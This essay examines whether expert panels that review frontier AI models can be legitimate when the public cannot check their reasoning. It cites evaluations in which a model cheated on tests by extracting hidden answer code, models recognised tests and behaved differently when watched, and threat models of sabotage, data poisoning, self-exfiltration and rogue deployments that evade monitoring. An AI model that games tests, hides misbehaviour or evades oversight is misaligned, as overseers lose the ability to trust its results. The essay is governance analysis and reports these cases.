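# Expert review panels for frontier AI and the consent of a public that cannot check their work

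## What the reviewers judge and why the public cannot check it

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the software around them. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. These companies test whether their own systems could help with cyberattacks or weapons, act against their operators' intentions, or pose other dangers. Developers have an interest in favourable results, so governments and the companies themselves have begun to bring in outsiders. In this report, a review panel is a small body of technical reviewers with authority to judge a developer's AI systems or safety practices. The panel gives a verdict, for example that a risk is "very low" or that a safeguard is adequate.

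There are several kinds of review panel. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test models for the state, often before release. Embedded evaluators are outside reviewers who work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. Statutory auditors are private firms that developers must hire by law, much as large companies must hire financial auditors. Industry standards bodies write safety rules for their members and may certify those who follow them. Scientific panels advise a government or regulator but do not make the decision.

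### Delegation, legitimacy and acceptance

Suppose seven reviewers examine a company's new model and report that the risk of a catastrophe from it is "very low". The published version of their report leaves out some evidence because it is confidential. The government allows the model's release based on the report. The citizens who would be harmed if the reviewers were wrong can read the verdict but only some of the reasoning.

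The government has delegated to the panel. Delegation transfers a decision, or the judgement on which it rests, from a principal to an agent who acts in the principal's name. Here the principal is the public, through its representatives, and the agent is the panel. A review can also take place without delegation. For example, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous autonomous abilities, reported in June on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight on which the public could rely.

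Legitimacy is the right to decide for others, while perceived legitimacy is people's acceptance of the decision. Either can exist without the other. The public might accept the seven because they have a famous chair and good press, even though nobody with the power to appoint them did so. Or a parliament might have set them up by the proper procedure, and half the country might still not believe them. An opinion poll measures only acceptance. Evidence of a right to decide has to come from authorisation, the act (a statute, an executive order or a contract) that gives the panel its power, and from accountability, the duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences.

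Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, follows a tradition in political theory that considers a decision legitimate only if its makers can justify it with reasons accessible to the people it binds. By that standard, the seven reviewers have a problem even if they are honest and correct. The size of the problem depends on what keeps citizens from following their reasoning.

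### What a review contains

Capability tests measure what a system can do. METR gives models a set of software tasks and estimates a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In safeguard tests, reviewers try to defeat the barriers around a system. In work that METR published in March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents. In October METR published a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which one of its employees carried out with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

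Reviewers also inspect training and internal use, since a model can do damage inside the company long before customers see it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw "chain of thought", the text a model generates before it answers. They also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small ones but lacked the means to make them highly robust against countermeasures.

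Someone then has to turn all this into an argument. The closest real counterpart to the report of the seven is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had written the safety case itself. It listed eight ways the model might contribute to a later catastrophe, such as planting hidden flaws in code, poisoning the training data of future models, or copying itself out of the company's control. It answered these with four general claims, including that its tests had found no evidence of coherent dangerous goals and that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the tests. METR graded each claim on whether Anthropic had explained the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning held, and whether METR agreed. It agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it found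 significant issues in the reasoning and marked itself "uncertain" on the claim about hidden goals.

Reviewers can even agree with a developer's conclusion while finding its evidence inadequate. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic document, on the risk that the same model or a weaker one might cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed that this risk was very low but judged that Anthropic's evidence did not show it. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of how its staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would likely have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it was persuaded by evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own test results. A citizen who sees only "very low" cannot tell whether the reviewers found the developer's case convincing or reached the same conclusion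 from other evidence.

A verdict of "very low" risk also means little unless it specifies which risk. Anthropic's sabotage report aimed to cover only sabotage. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes three areas of study: alignment (whether a system pursues the goals its developer intended), control (whether it could get away with serious harm), and how far AI is speeding up AI research. These do not include biological weapons, and a different non-profit, SecureBio, is reviewing Anthropic's chapter on those. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that audits cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI. If the seven looked only at sabotage, their verdict does not cover most of that list.

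### Technical difficulty, secrecy and cost

Much of what METR wrote about Opus 4.6 is public, but most readers could not check it. METR objected, for instance, that Anthropic traced the danger of bad goals mainly to reinforcement learning (training by reward), when such goals could also come from earlier stages of training. An intelligent doctor or lawyer can read that objection but cannot tell whether it is serious or minor. Such readers are in a state of epistemic dependence, meaning that any belief they hold on the matter rests on the word of others because they cannot assess the evidence themselves.

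More documents would not change this. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors primarily need access to people. If professionals can't cope with that many documents, citizens can't either. Citizens need a competent explanation of the technical material, and other competent people who would speak up if the explanation were wrong.

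Secrecy is a separate obstacle, for experts as well as the public. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that some details of its safety work could help malicious actors and that others, such as those about computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. Privacy is another reason. Reuters's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) reports that even the METR staff who have worked inside Anthropic since October 2026 are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture.

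The Opus 4.6 review gives some idea of how much secrecy matters in practice. Anthropic cut five passages from the public version of its report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. It also privately answered more than two dozen questions from METR. Its answers about what its training rewarded led METR to downgrade one objection from "significant" to "minor", but readers get only an outline of the reasons. METR stated that the redacted passages had no large influence on its conclusions, though readers have only its word for this. If METR is right, secrecy was a smaller obstacle in this case than technical difficulty.

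Sometimes disclosure alone would solve the problem. Rost gives the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It is a fairly simple statistical model, and any reviewer with statistical training could assess it if its owner disclosed the method, which it treats as a trade secret. Where there are good reasons for secrecy, as there presumably are for instructions for defeating safeguards, the solution has to be a trustworthy reviewer who is allowed to see the material and answers publicly for the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues base their case for auditing on this, and point out that financial auditors and product-testing laboratories already work with confidential information in this way.

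Even a university laboratory with all the right skills, reviewing a developer with nothing to hide, would need the model in the form the reviewers had, the computing power to run it on long tasks, and weeks of skilled labour. Developers give METR free access and computing credit, but a critic who doubts METR's results has no claim to either. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that external evaluators themselves often receive limited access to models, limited information and little time. Explaining a review in plain language does not give a second team the money, machines and right of access it needs to repeat the work. The second team would also have to work quickly, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

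Neither publishing everything nor publishing a simple summary is the right remedy. If the seven reviewers released every file they had seen, rival laboratories would learn a good deal and attackers might too, but most citizens would be little better able to check the work. Outside experts could not test a clear summary written for general readers.

### When the tests themselves fall short

In 2026 the reviewers, too, have large gaps in their knowledge, because their methods lag behind the systems they review. Krywko reports that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit of a frontier AI company involves.

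METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how serious the lag can be. The model often cheated, by which METR means that it exploited faults in the test or used forbidden shortcuts, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same test software. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Excluding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. METR regarded none of these figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. That judgement may well be sound, but METR based it on the general trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores, which came from OpenAI, rather than on its own time-horizon measurement.

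A harder problem is that some models recognise tests. METR disagreed with Anthropic over Opus 4.6 mainly because it thought this "evaluation awareness" might have weakened the results of the alignment tests. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, reported in August 2026 that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. They kept the tasks the same and varied the user's identity. When the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory, the answers tended to be more cautious and the reasoning longer and more critical, though the effects were small on average. A panel should worry more about what Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko: the written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but this is no longer visible in newer models.

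Experts disagree about what to do. Chiodo wants to sample a model's behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is watching. Steinhardt replies that random samples of ordinary use do not let anyone anticipate new problems. METR thinks deep access to a company's internal systems is necessary to find out whether models are merely getting better at evading the monitors. Rost holds that even full access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and training logs does not solve the problem. He also suggests that disclosure works for simple systems and fails for the most capable ones. He offers this as a hypothesis because it rests on one author's ratings of six cases, and weaker institutions may explain the failures in the cases with the most capable systems.

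Test recognition also makes results hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, which METR found partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI's checks would also catch worse tendencies. METR said it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. If a model did well on the seven reviewers' tests, they therefore could not tell from the tests alone whether it behaved well or had learned to hide its misbehaviour.

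Other sceptics think such tests exaggerate the danger. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* (2025) describes a report by the UK's AI Security Institute which found that many tests for "scheming", or covert misbehaviour, relied on anecdote and lacked hypotheses and control conditions. Researchers who build the tests reply that extreme scenarios show what a model can do in particular circumstances, even if they do not prove that it will do so in ordinary use. Both points can be right, so a panel may overstate the danger as well as understate it.

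Reviewers depend on the developer, too. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of assurance, and auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible and place the best current practice at the lowest. In a small example of this dependence from the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments on covert side tasks had methodological flaws and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught errors in the company's other experiments.

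Everyone had access to one part of METR's evidence on Opus 4.6, which was that the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident. METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident in its conclusion without this evidence. The seven reviewers won't have any such evidence, because they have to give their verdict before release.

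## The argument that rule by uncheckable experts is illegitimate

A citizen who objects to the seven reviewers need not think they got the model wrong. She can grant that they are honest and able, and still deny that they have any right to decide how much risk she lives with. Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who hold power over others must justify that power to them.
2. A justification that people cannot assess does not justify the power to them.
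3. Most citizens cannot assess a review panel's reasoning.
4. Therefore the panel has not justified its power to most citizens, and it has no right to decide for them.

The technical difficulty, secrecy and cost of AI reviews make it hard to deny that most citizens cannot check the reasoning. A defender of review panels therefore has to reject one of the other premises or show that the three together do not support the conclusion.

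### Public reason

The demand that rulers justify their power to the ruled belongs to a tradition called public reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* traces it to Hobbes, Kant and Rousseau. The tradition usually starts from the premise that nobody is naturally subject to anyone else's authority, so anyone who claims a right to command owes the others a justification.

The American philosopher John Rawls gave the tradition its best-known modern form. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls (2005) held that political power is fully proper only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal people, can reasonably be expected to endorse in the light of ideals "acceptable to their common human reason". It isn't enough for the justification to be true, since sensible people disagree about religion and the meaning of life and will go on doing so. Estlund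 (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, argues that even if the pope had direct knowledge of God's will, this would not entitle a state to coerce atheists in the name of Catholic doctrine.

Rawls let citizens appeal to the methods and conclusions of science "when these are not controversial", without expecting them to work through all the science behind a law. Badano and Bonotti quote this condition in *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement*, where they defend "accessibility", roughly the view that a public reason is one that citizens can judge by standards they share, even if they do not all accept the reason itself. On that view, a toxicologist's calculation can serve as a public reason even for a citizen who could not repeat it, as long as it can be judged by rules of evidence that she also accepts.

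This makes the objection weaker against established science than against AI review. Jønch-Clausen and Kappel, in *Scientific Facts and Methods in Public Reason*, complain that Rawls never explained when science counts as uncontroversial, or why controversial science should stay out of political justification. But much of AI review probably doesn't count as uncontroversial yet, wherever the line is drawn. METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether a model's ability to recognise tests had weakened the test results, and auditors have no agreed standard for a rigorous audit of a frontier AI company. An official who relied on the seven reviewers could not claim that the science behind their judgment was uncontroversial.

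Another objection is that a review panel may have no power over citizens. Estlund ties legitimacy to coercion, by which he means mainly violence and imprisonment. A panel that approves a model for release coerces nobody in this sense, and if it refuses, only the developer faces coercion. *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (Rawls, 1997) also limits public reason to fundamental political questions, which would exclude the approval of most software.

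I don't think citizens lose their complaint this way, and the philosopher Philip Pettit would agree. He holds that people are unfree if someone else has an uncontrolled power to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person never uses it.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) uses Pettit's idea to test whether a highly capable AI system could ever govern people legitimately. If exposing people to serious danger counts as interference, which would be odd to deny, then a panel with the final say has power over everyone in danger. That power still needs to be justified, at least where a wrong verdict could gravely harm people who had no part in the decision.

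### Being right and being in charge

Estlund thinks that knowing best, an obvious justification for the seven's authority, can never be enough. He breaks the case for expert rule into three claims: some political decisions are better than others, a few people know better than the rest which these are, and their knowledge entitles them to rule. He accepts the first two, the second because some people plainly judge decisions worse than others do. He rejects the step from knowledge to a right to rule, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Patients have good reason to follow a doctor's advice, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

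Estlund explains the fallacy with a test of acceptability, under which nobody has legitimate power over another person without a justification that all "qualified" points of view could accept. Crazy and vicious views do not qualify, so a Nazi's objection has no weight. A mistaken view can still qualify, and Estlund deliberately leaves the exact boundary open. He then argues that no matter who is said to be politically wiser than the rest, the claim will be unacceptable to some qualified point of view. His *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, applies the same reasoning to economists, though he called this a conjecture.

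Estlund places an extra burden of justification on arrangements that subject some people formally and permanently to the rule of others. Review panels are a milder case because they have a narrow task and a fixed term. His argument is also about political wisdom, whereas few reasonable people would deny that the seven reviewers know more than the average voter about reinforcement learning. In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund remarks that technical expertise is easier to grant, but that less follows from it about the experts' authority. Knowing how likely a model is to sabotage its developer does not settle how much sabotage risk a country should accept. Defenders of review panels therefore need a better argument than the reviewers' expertise, though the expert/boss fallacy does not show that the panels are illegitimate.

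Defenders of epistocracy, a system that gives more political power to the knowledgeable, take the opposite view. Brennan argues in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* that citizens have a right to competent decisions by competent people, and that universal suffrage violates this right. He concludes that states should usually restrict the vote to citizens with enough political competence. He concedes that epistocracy seems to fail Estlund's test but considers it less unjust than letting everyone vote.

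Estlund's reply starts from John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Estlund grants that education helps people to rule well, but the educated may also share faults that cancel the benefit. If the people who sought education were more racist than the rest, giving them more votes could make decisions worse. A reasonable person can therefore deny that the educated would rule better, without denying the value of education. The same worry applies to seven reviewers who all trained in the same few laboratories. Even if Brennan is correct that people have a right to competent decisions, that right only rules out incompetent reviewers. It doesn't determine which of the competent candidates should have the power, or who should choose them.

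### Expertise and equal citizenship

Liberal democracy is supposed to be government by discussion, in which citizens can follow and answer one another. In *What is the Problem with Experts?*, the philosopher of social science Stephen Turner (2001) identifies two difficulties that expertise raises for this form of government. Expertise may create inequalities that turn rule by citizens into a sham. The state may also be unable to stay neutral between opinions while it pays for expert opinions, depends on them and gives them special status.

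Both difficulties could arise with the seven reviewers. A member of parliament who opposes the release might be told that the panel found the risk "very low". Nobody in the chamber knows enough to argue about whether the model recognised that it was being tested, so the debate would end. The state would also have given official standing to one side of an unresolved dispute, since some researchers think tests for covert misbehaviour exaggerate the danger and others think they miss it.

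Holst and Molander's *Public deliberation and the fact of expertise* quotes a dilemma that Turner posed in a later book. We must give up either the idea of government by generally intelligible discussion or the idea that a few people have genuine knowledge that most others cannot understand. The second idea is hard to give up in the case of AI. For example, METR's objections to Anthropic's safety case were either sound or unsound, and most voters could not have said which.

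Turner concludes that expertise and liberal democracy can in principle coexist. He borrows the sociologist Robert Merton's idea of "cognitive authority", which experts have only to the extent that other people accept their claims. The public rejects many such claims, and in that sense ultimate authority stays with the people.

This answer has limits for a review panel. People can refuse only the claims they hear about, and a panel that reports privately to a ministry or a company never has to persuade the public. Even where the public accepts a panel's claims, the panel gains only perceived legitimacy.

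### Depending on experts is rational

The premise that a justification must be one people can assess looks doubtful, because many reasonable beliefs fail that test. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists some of his own, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because its carburettor needs rebuilding. He had no evidence for either, but he thinks such beliefs can be rational.

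Suppose Ann has evidence for a claim and Bob does not, but Bob has good reason to think that Ann has done the inquiry needed to get it. Hardwig argues that Bob then has good reason to believe the claim, even if he could not do the inquiry himself, judge Ann's evidence or even understand it. Bob's evidence is about Ann. Learning that she is competent does not strengthen the case for the claim itself, and somebody in the chain of trust must have the actual evidence.

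Hardwig thinks refusing to rely on experts is worse, because a person who insisted on checking everything would end up with crude and untested beliefs. And if relying on others were irrational, people would become less rational the more their society knew.

Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics article on the production of charmed particles. It had 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and one of the five groups that analysed it spent about 60 more person-years on roughly a third of it. The teams measured 300,000 events and isolated 47 that mattered. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the article. All were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to physical theory that the result might require. The seven reviewers would be in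 a similar position, because the one who attacks the safeguards has to trust the one who reads the training records.

If this kind of dependence made a belief unjustified, beliefs based on particle physics and on AI review would both be unjustified. Hardwig's argument therefore defeats the premise as a claim about belief, but only under certain conditions, which AI review meets poorly.

Hardwig allows a layman to refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, is lying, is covering for colleagues or is giving in to pressure. These concerns matter less among experts, who can test one another's arguments and will detect a colleague's bias. That safeguard worked in the physics case, where one of the 99 authors expected another group to produce a considerably better measurement within three years. Outside experts who suspect bias in an AI review may have no access to the model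 and no way to repeat the work.

Hardwig also admits that when experts disagree, a layman who cannot tell which of them are best has no rational way to choose between them, and should suspend judgement if possible. He assumes that sustained inquiry helps to answer the question. METR's inquiry into GPT-5.6 Sol produced several time-horizon figures, none of which METR considered robust. A citizen who hesitates to defer to reviewers in such a case is not irrational by Hardwig's own standards.

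Even where the conditions hold, Hardwig shows only that citizens may believe the panel. To infer that the panel may also decide for them would be to commit Estlund's fallacy. Part of Hardwig's answer still applies, though. Bob doesn't need to understand Ann's evidence, but he does need reasons to trust her, and philosophers such as Alvin Goldman and Elizabeth Anderson have tried to say what those reasons could be for a layperson.

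### Courts, central banks and drug regulators

Democracies already give power to bodies whose reasoning most people cannot follow. Few citizens could check a judgment on tax law, a central bank's model of inflation or the statistics of a drug trial. If the seven reviewers' power is illegitimate for this reason, the power of all these bodies seems to be illegitimate too. Holst and Molander use "the fact of expertise" to mean that modern democracies cannot avoid depending on experts. They criticise opponents of expert power for arguing as if some workable form of democracy were free of this problem.

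This argument would also make the developer's own decisions illegitimate. Abolishing the panel would leave the company, not citizens, to decide whether its model is safe enough. The company has a financial interest in the answer, and the public can check its reasoning even less than the panel's. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, makes a related complaint that AI companies set rules for the public without authority from any political community.

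In its original form, the objection would also condemn older expert bodies that are accepted as legitimate. But the comparison with those bodies does not show that AI review panels are legitimate, because the panels mostly lack the older bodies' advantages. Rost argues that delegation to such bodies works because legislatures and voters can monitor them, judge their performance and take the power back. He also discusses the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, for whom an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People can judge this from the authority's record without understanding its reasoning.

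Central banks, drug regulators and courts all give outsiders some basis for judging their work. A shopper can see whether prices are rising without understanding the central bank's model. Drug regulators use controlled trials, a method whose strengths and weaknesses researchers have studied for decades, and they can withdraw a drug if patients report harm. Courts publish reasons for their rulings, higher courts can reverse those rulings, and a parliament can often change the law that the court applied.

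Even a good AI review panel cannot easily build up a record of this kind. Suppose the seven clear ten models, and no catastrophe follows. The probability of that clean record was about 99% if each model had a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, and still about 90% if the chance was one in a hundred. Ten releases without a catastrophe are therefore very weak evidence about which kind of panel the public has. Ruling out a risk of one in a hundred with 95% confidence would take about 300 such releases in a row, assuming the models all carry the same risk, which they surely don't. A record is better evidence about common failures, such as jailbreaks that the reviewers missed, but these are not what people fear most.

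Expert review of AI also has weaker methods than drug regulation or the courts, and its mistakes are harder to correct. Reviewers are still working out how to test models that may detect when they are being tested. A regulator can withdraw a drug and a higher court can free a prisoner, although neither can make up for all the harm already done. A government might be able to order an AI model off the market, but it could not recall stolen copies or undo a successful attack.

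A new panel is not illegitimate simply because it has no track record. Every drug regulator began without one, and none could have started if one had been required. But the lack of a track record is a reason to give a new panel less power at first and to make that power easy to withdraw.

### Justifying verdicts and justifying arrangements

The objection treats two questions as one. The first is why the seven panel members think this model is safe enough, and the second is why these seven people, under these rules, get to give a verdict. Citizens may be able to assess the case for the arrangement even if they cannot assess the reasoning behind the verdict.

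Even if our citizen understands nothing about reinforcement learning, she can understand that parliament appointed the seven for three years, that none of them owns shares in an AI company, that they must publish their disagreements, that a second team can inspect the same files, and that a minister who answers to parliament can overrule the panel. She can also object to any of this. For example, she might think three years is too long, or she might not trust the minister.

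Rawls's principle fits this view, since it requires citizens to be able to endorse the essentials of a constitution, not every decision made under it. Estlund separates several stages of justification, from principles of justice through constitutions and laws to administrative policies, and allows that his test could apply at every stage. But he also defines legitimacy by the process that produced a command, so the justification of a single verdict could simply be that a properly authorised panel reached it by the proper procedure.

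Abiri takes a similar position on decisions by AI systems. Where nobody can explain each decision, he suggests publishing stable principles for the whole system, giving plain-language reasons for the decisions that matter most, and letting people ask for a review. He is concerned with what makes people accept power as rightful, so his proposals address perceived legitimacy more directly than the right to decide.

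Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that people don't have to choose between democracy and epistocracy, because a well-functioning representative democracy tends to put more knowledgeable people in power anyway, in ways that escape Estlund's objections. A panel that an elected legislature creates and can abolish has a similar defence. People need to accept only that the legislature had the right to give the panel's seven members this job, not that those members are wiser citizens than everyone else.

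A fair and well-authorised arrangement also has to work. Estlund makes this point about democracy with the example of tossing a coin to choose between two policies. The toss gives everyone equal influence on the result, since nobody has any, but nobody would accept it as a way to govern because people expect a political procedure to do better than chance. A panel of honest reviewers with no shares and a three-year term could still be no better than a coin at spotting a dangerous model. So the case for the arrangement has to include some reason to think its verdicts are reliable, and people outside the field must be able to assess that reason.

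This leaves a narrower objection:

1. The arrangement that gives a panel its power must have a justification that citizens can assess.
2. That justification must include reasons to think that the panel is reliable and that someone can correct its mistakes.
3. AI review panels mostly lack the long records, settled methods and channels of correction that provide such reasons elsewhere.
4. Therefore citizens do not yet have good enough reason to give these panels wide or final power.

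This version of the argument does not imply that courts and central banks are illegitimate or that voters must learn machine learning. It is also compatible with panels that have limited power, such as the power to delay a release until ministers have decided. But reviewers cannot overcome the objection just by being right or by writing a clearer report. A legislature could create channels of correction in a single statute. Settled methods will take longer to develop, and for the rarest catastrophes even a long record would be weak evidence.

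## Where a panel's authority comes from

To justify a panel like the one with seven reviewers, its founders must first explain who gave the reviewers their job. In a democracy, the obvious answer is that the public did, by consenting. Consent could mean that each person agreed, that their elected representatives agreed, or that people would have agreed if asked under the right conditions.

### What consent could mean

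Nobody could collect individual consent, the kind a patient gives her surgeon, for the release of an AI model. If criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer whether or not they have ever used a chatbot. And if every possible victim had to agree, any one person could block every release.

John Locke argued that people who live under a government's protection tacitly consent to its laws. In his 1748 essay *Of the Original Contract*, David Hume replied that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language has no real choice about staying in his country. Hume compared Locke's view to claiming that a man carried aboard a ship asleep accepts the captain's authority because he doesn't jump into the sea. Locke's argument is even weaker for AI, because moving abroad would not put anyone out of reach of a large cyberattack.

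Consent through representatives requires less of each person. Voters elect a legislature, which passes a law creating the panel. A citizen may have voted for the losing side and may dislike the law, but she had an equal vote in choosing the people who made it, and she can vote against them next time. Her vote is a crude way to control AI policy, since the same election also settles taxes, schools and wars. The US Congress can authorise a panel on behalf of Americans, but a failure could also hurt people in Kenya or Brazil, who have no vote for Congress. None of the national schemes for reviewing AI solves that problem.

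Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if they were reasonable and well informed. Philosophers in Rawls's tradition often use it, and it seems to suit a subject that most citizens can't follow. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract isn't a contract. If a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he learned its value, a buyer can't make him sell it at that price on Wednesday. His hypothetical agreement may help show whether a price is fair, but it doesn't bind him.

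Hypothetical consent can therefore help in designing a panel. If no reasonable person would accept reviewers who own shares in the company under review, the rules should exclude them. But it doesn't determine which of several acceptable groups of reviewers should serve. When the decision binds everyone, elected representatives are left to make that choice.

### Why legislators hand decisions to agencies

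Representatives lack technical knowledge, but they could take expert advice and still make the decision themselves. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone, who wrote about Europe's regulatory agencies in the 1990s, gave another reason to delegate: elected politicians find it hard to make believable long-term promises.

A government might sincerely promise to hold back dangerous models and still be tempted to allow a popular company's new model shortly before an election. The economic gains from a release would come quickly, while a disaster might never come or might happen under the next government. Companies can foresee this temptation, so they have less reason to take the promise seriously. The promise becomes more credible if the law gives the decision to an agency that ministers can't easily direct. Governments make central banks independent for much the same reason, since ministers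 like low interest rates before an election.

Majone thought this justified independence only for some kinds of decisions. Independent agencies could handle policies that aim to make society as a whole better off, but elected majorities should decide policies that take from some people to give to others. He also thought that an agency's legitimacy depended on how it was created and how it worked. A democratic statute should define its powers and objectives, elected officials should appoint its leaders, and the agency should give reasons that courts can review.

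Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix replied in 2006 that Majone's distinction is less clear in practice, because many policies that raise efficiency also create winners and losers. Releasing an AI model could likewise make most people slightly richer, put some translators out of work and expose everyone to a small risk of catastrophe. A panel that compares these effects is not making a purely technical judgement.

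Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set stricter terms in *Unelected Power* (2018). He accepted Majone's argument about credible promises but wanted legislators to meet several conditions before they gave power to an independent agency:

- Legislators must set a goal clear enough for outsiders to tell whether the agency is meeting it.
- The agency must not make large choices about who gains and who loses, or about society's basic values.
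- The agency must publish the principles by which it will use its discretion.
- The legislature must be able to oversee both the agency's work and the scheme itself.

Tucker also wanted good reason to expect that the agency's tools would work, and a community of outside experts who could debate its decisions. AI reviewers would struggle with both because they have no settled methods yet and most outside experts can't access the evidence.

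His conditions apply to agencies with real power and strong protection from politicians. A committee that only advises a minister could fail several of them without much harm, because the minister remains responsible. The conditions matter more as a panel's verdict comes closer to being the final decision.

### Panels that a statute creates

The European Union's scientific panel has a conventional legal basis. Article 68 of the 2024 AI Act requires the European Commission to establish a panel of independent experts. An implementing regulation of March 2025 allows up to 60 members, whom the Commission appoints for renewable two-year terms. They advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

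Under Article 90, the panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. It must give its reasons. The Commission may then request information from the developer or evaluate the model, but the alert doesn't oblige it to act.

The panel's goal is loose by Tucker's standards. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers harm to public health, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and competent reviewers could easily disagree about what falls under it. An agency that could ban models on this basis would be hard to hold to its purpose. But the panel can only alert the Commission. The Commission makes the decision, and the European Parliament can force it to resign.

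The most detailed proposal in the United States is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on July 23, 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places heavier duties on those with larger revenues and AI budgets. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two kinds of outside review. Large developers would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow their published safety framework. Very large ones, with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need an independent verification organisation to judge whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. A company that faithfully follows a weak framework could pass the audit but should fail the second review.

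The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce license private firms as verifiers. Each applicant would propose its own tests and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find them adequate. Panels of experts could advise on granting and revoking licences. The bill would thus delegate authority from Congress to the Commerce Department and from there to private firms, with a legal document at each step.

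The bill does well on publication and oversight. The Under Secretary would have to make rules through "notice and comment", in which an agency publishes a draft and considers the public's replies. Congress's audit office would report every year on the market for verifiers and on whether they were independent of the industry. Verifiers could not suspend a model themselves. If one found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Congress would receive every order.

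The standard verifiers apply is the weaker part. They must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $10 billion in benefits but had a one in a thousand chance of causing an accident that killed 10,000 people, or ten deaths on average. If the verifier values each life at $10 million, the expected loss is $100 million, a hundredth of the benefits, and the model passes easily. Many people would refuse this trade, especially those who face the danger and get little of the benefit. The bill's definition doesn't settle how much extra weight a rare disaster should have, or whether it matters who bears the risk. Tucker would keep these choices about values and distribution with legislators.

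Fathom (2026), the non-profit that developed and promotes the verifier model, sees the standard as a strength. It argues that Congress should set one public goal, let verifiers compete on methods, and let the government revoke the licences of those whose work fails in practice. Methods that Congress wrote into the statute would indeed go out of date quickly. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) praises the bill for using the industry's specialists while leaving the department to set licensing criteria and intervene in emergencies. These are good reasons to let experts choose the tests, but weaker reasons to let them decide how much risk is acceptable.

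As introduced, the bill creates the Under Secretary, the official in the middle of the chain, in a single line of its definitions and lets the Secretary of Commerce appoint that official without a Senate vote. An essay on the forum LessWrong makes a related complaint in its title, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*. If that office were too weak to question a verifier's methods, Congress would in practice have delegated authority to private firms, whatever the statute provided.

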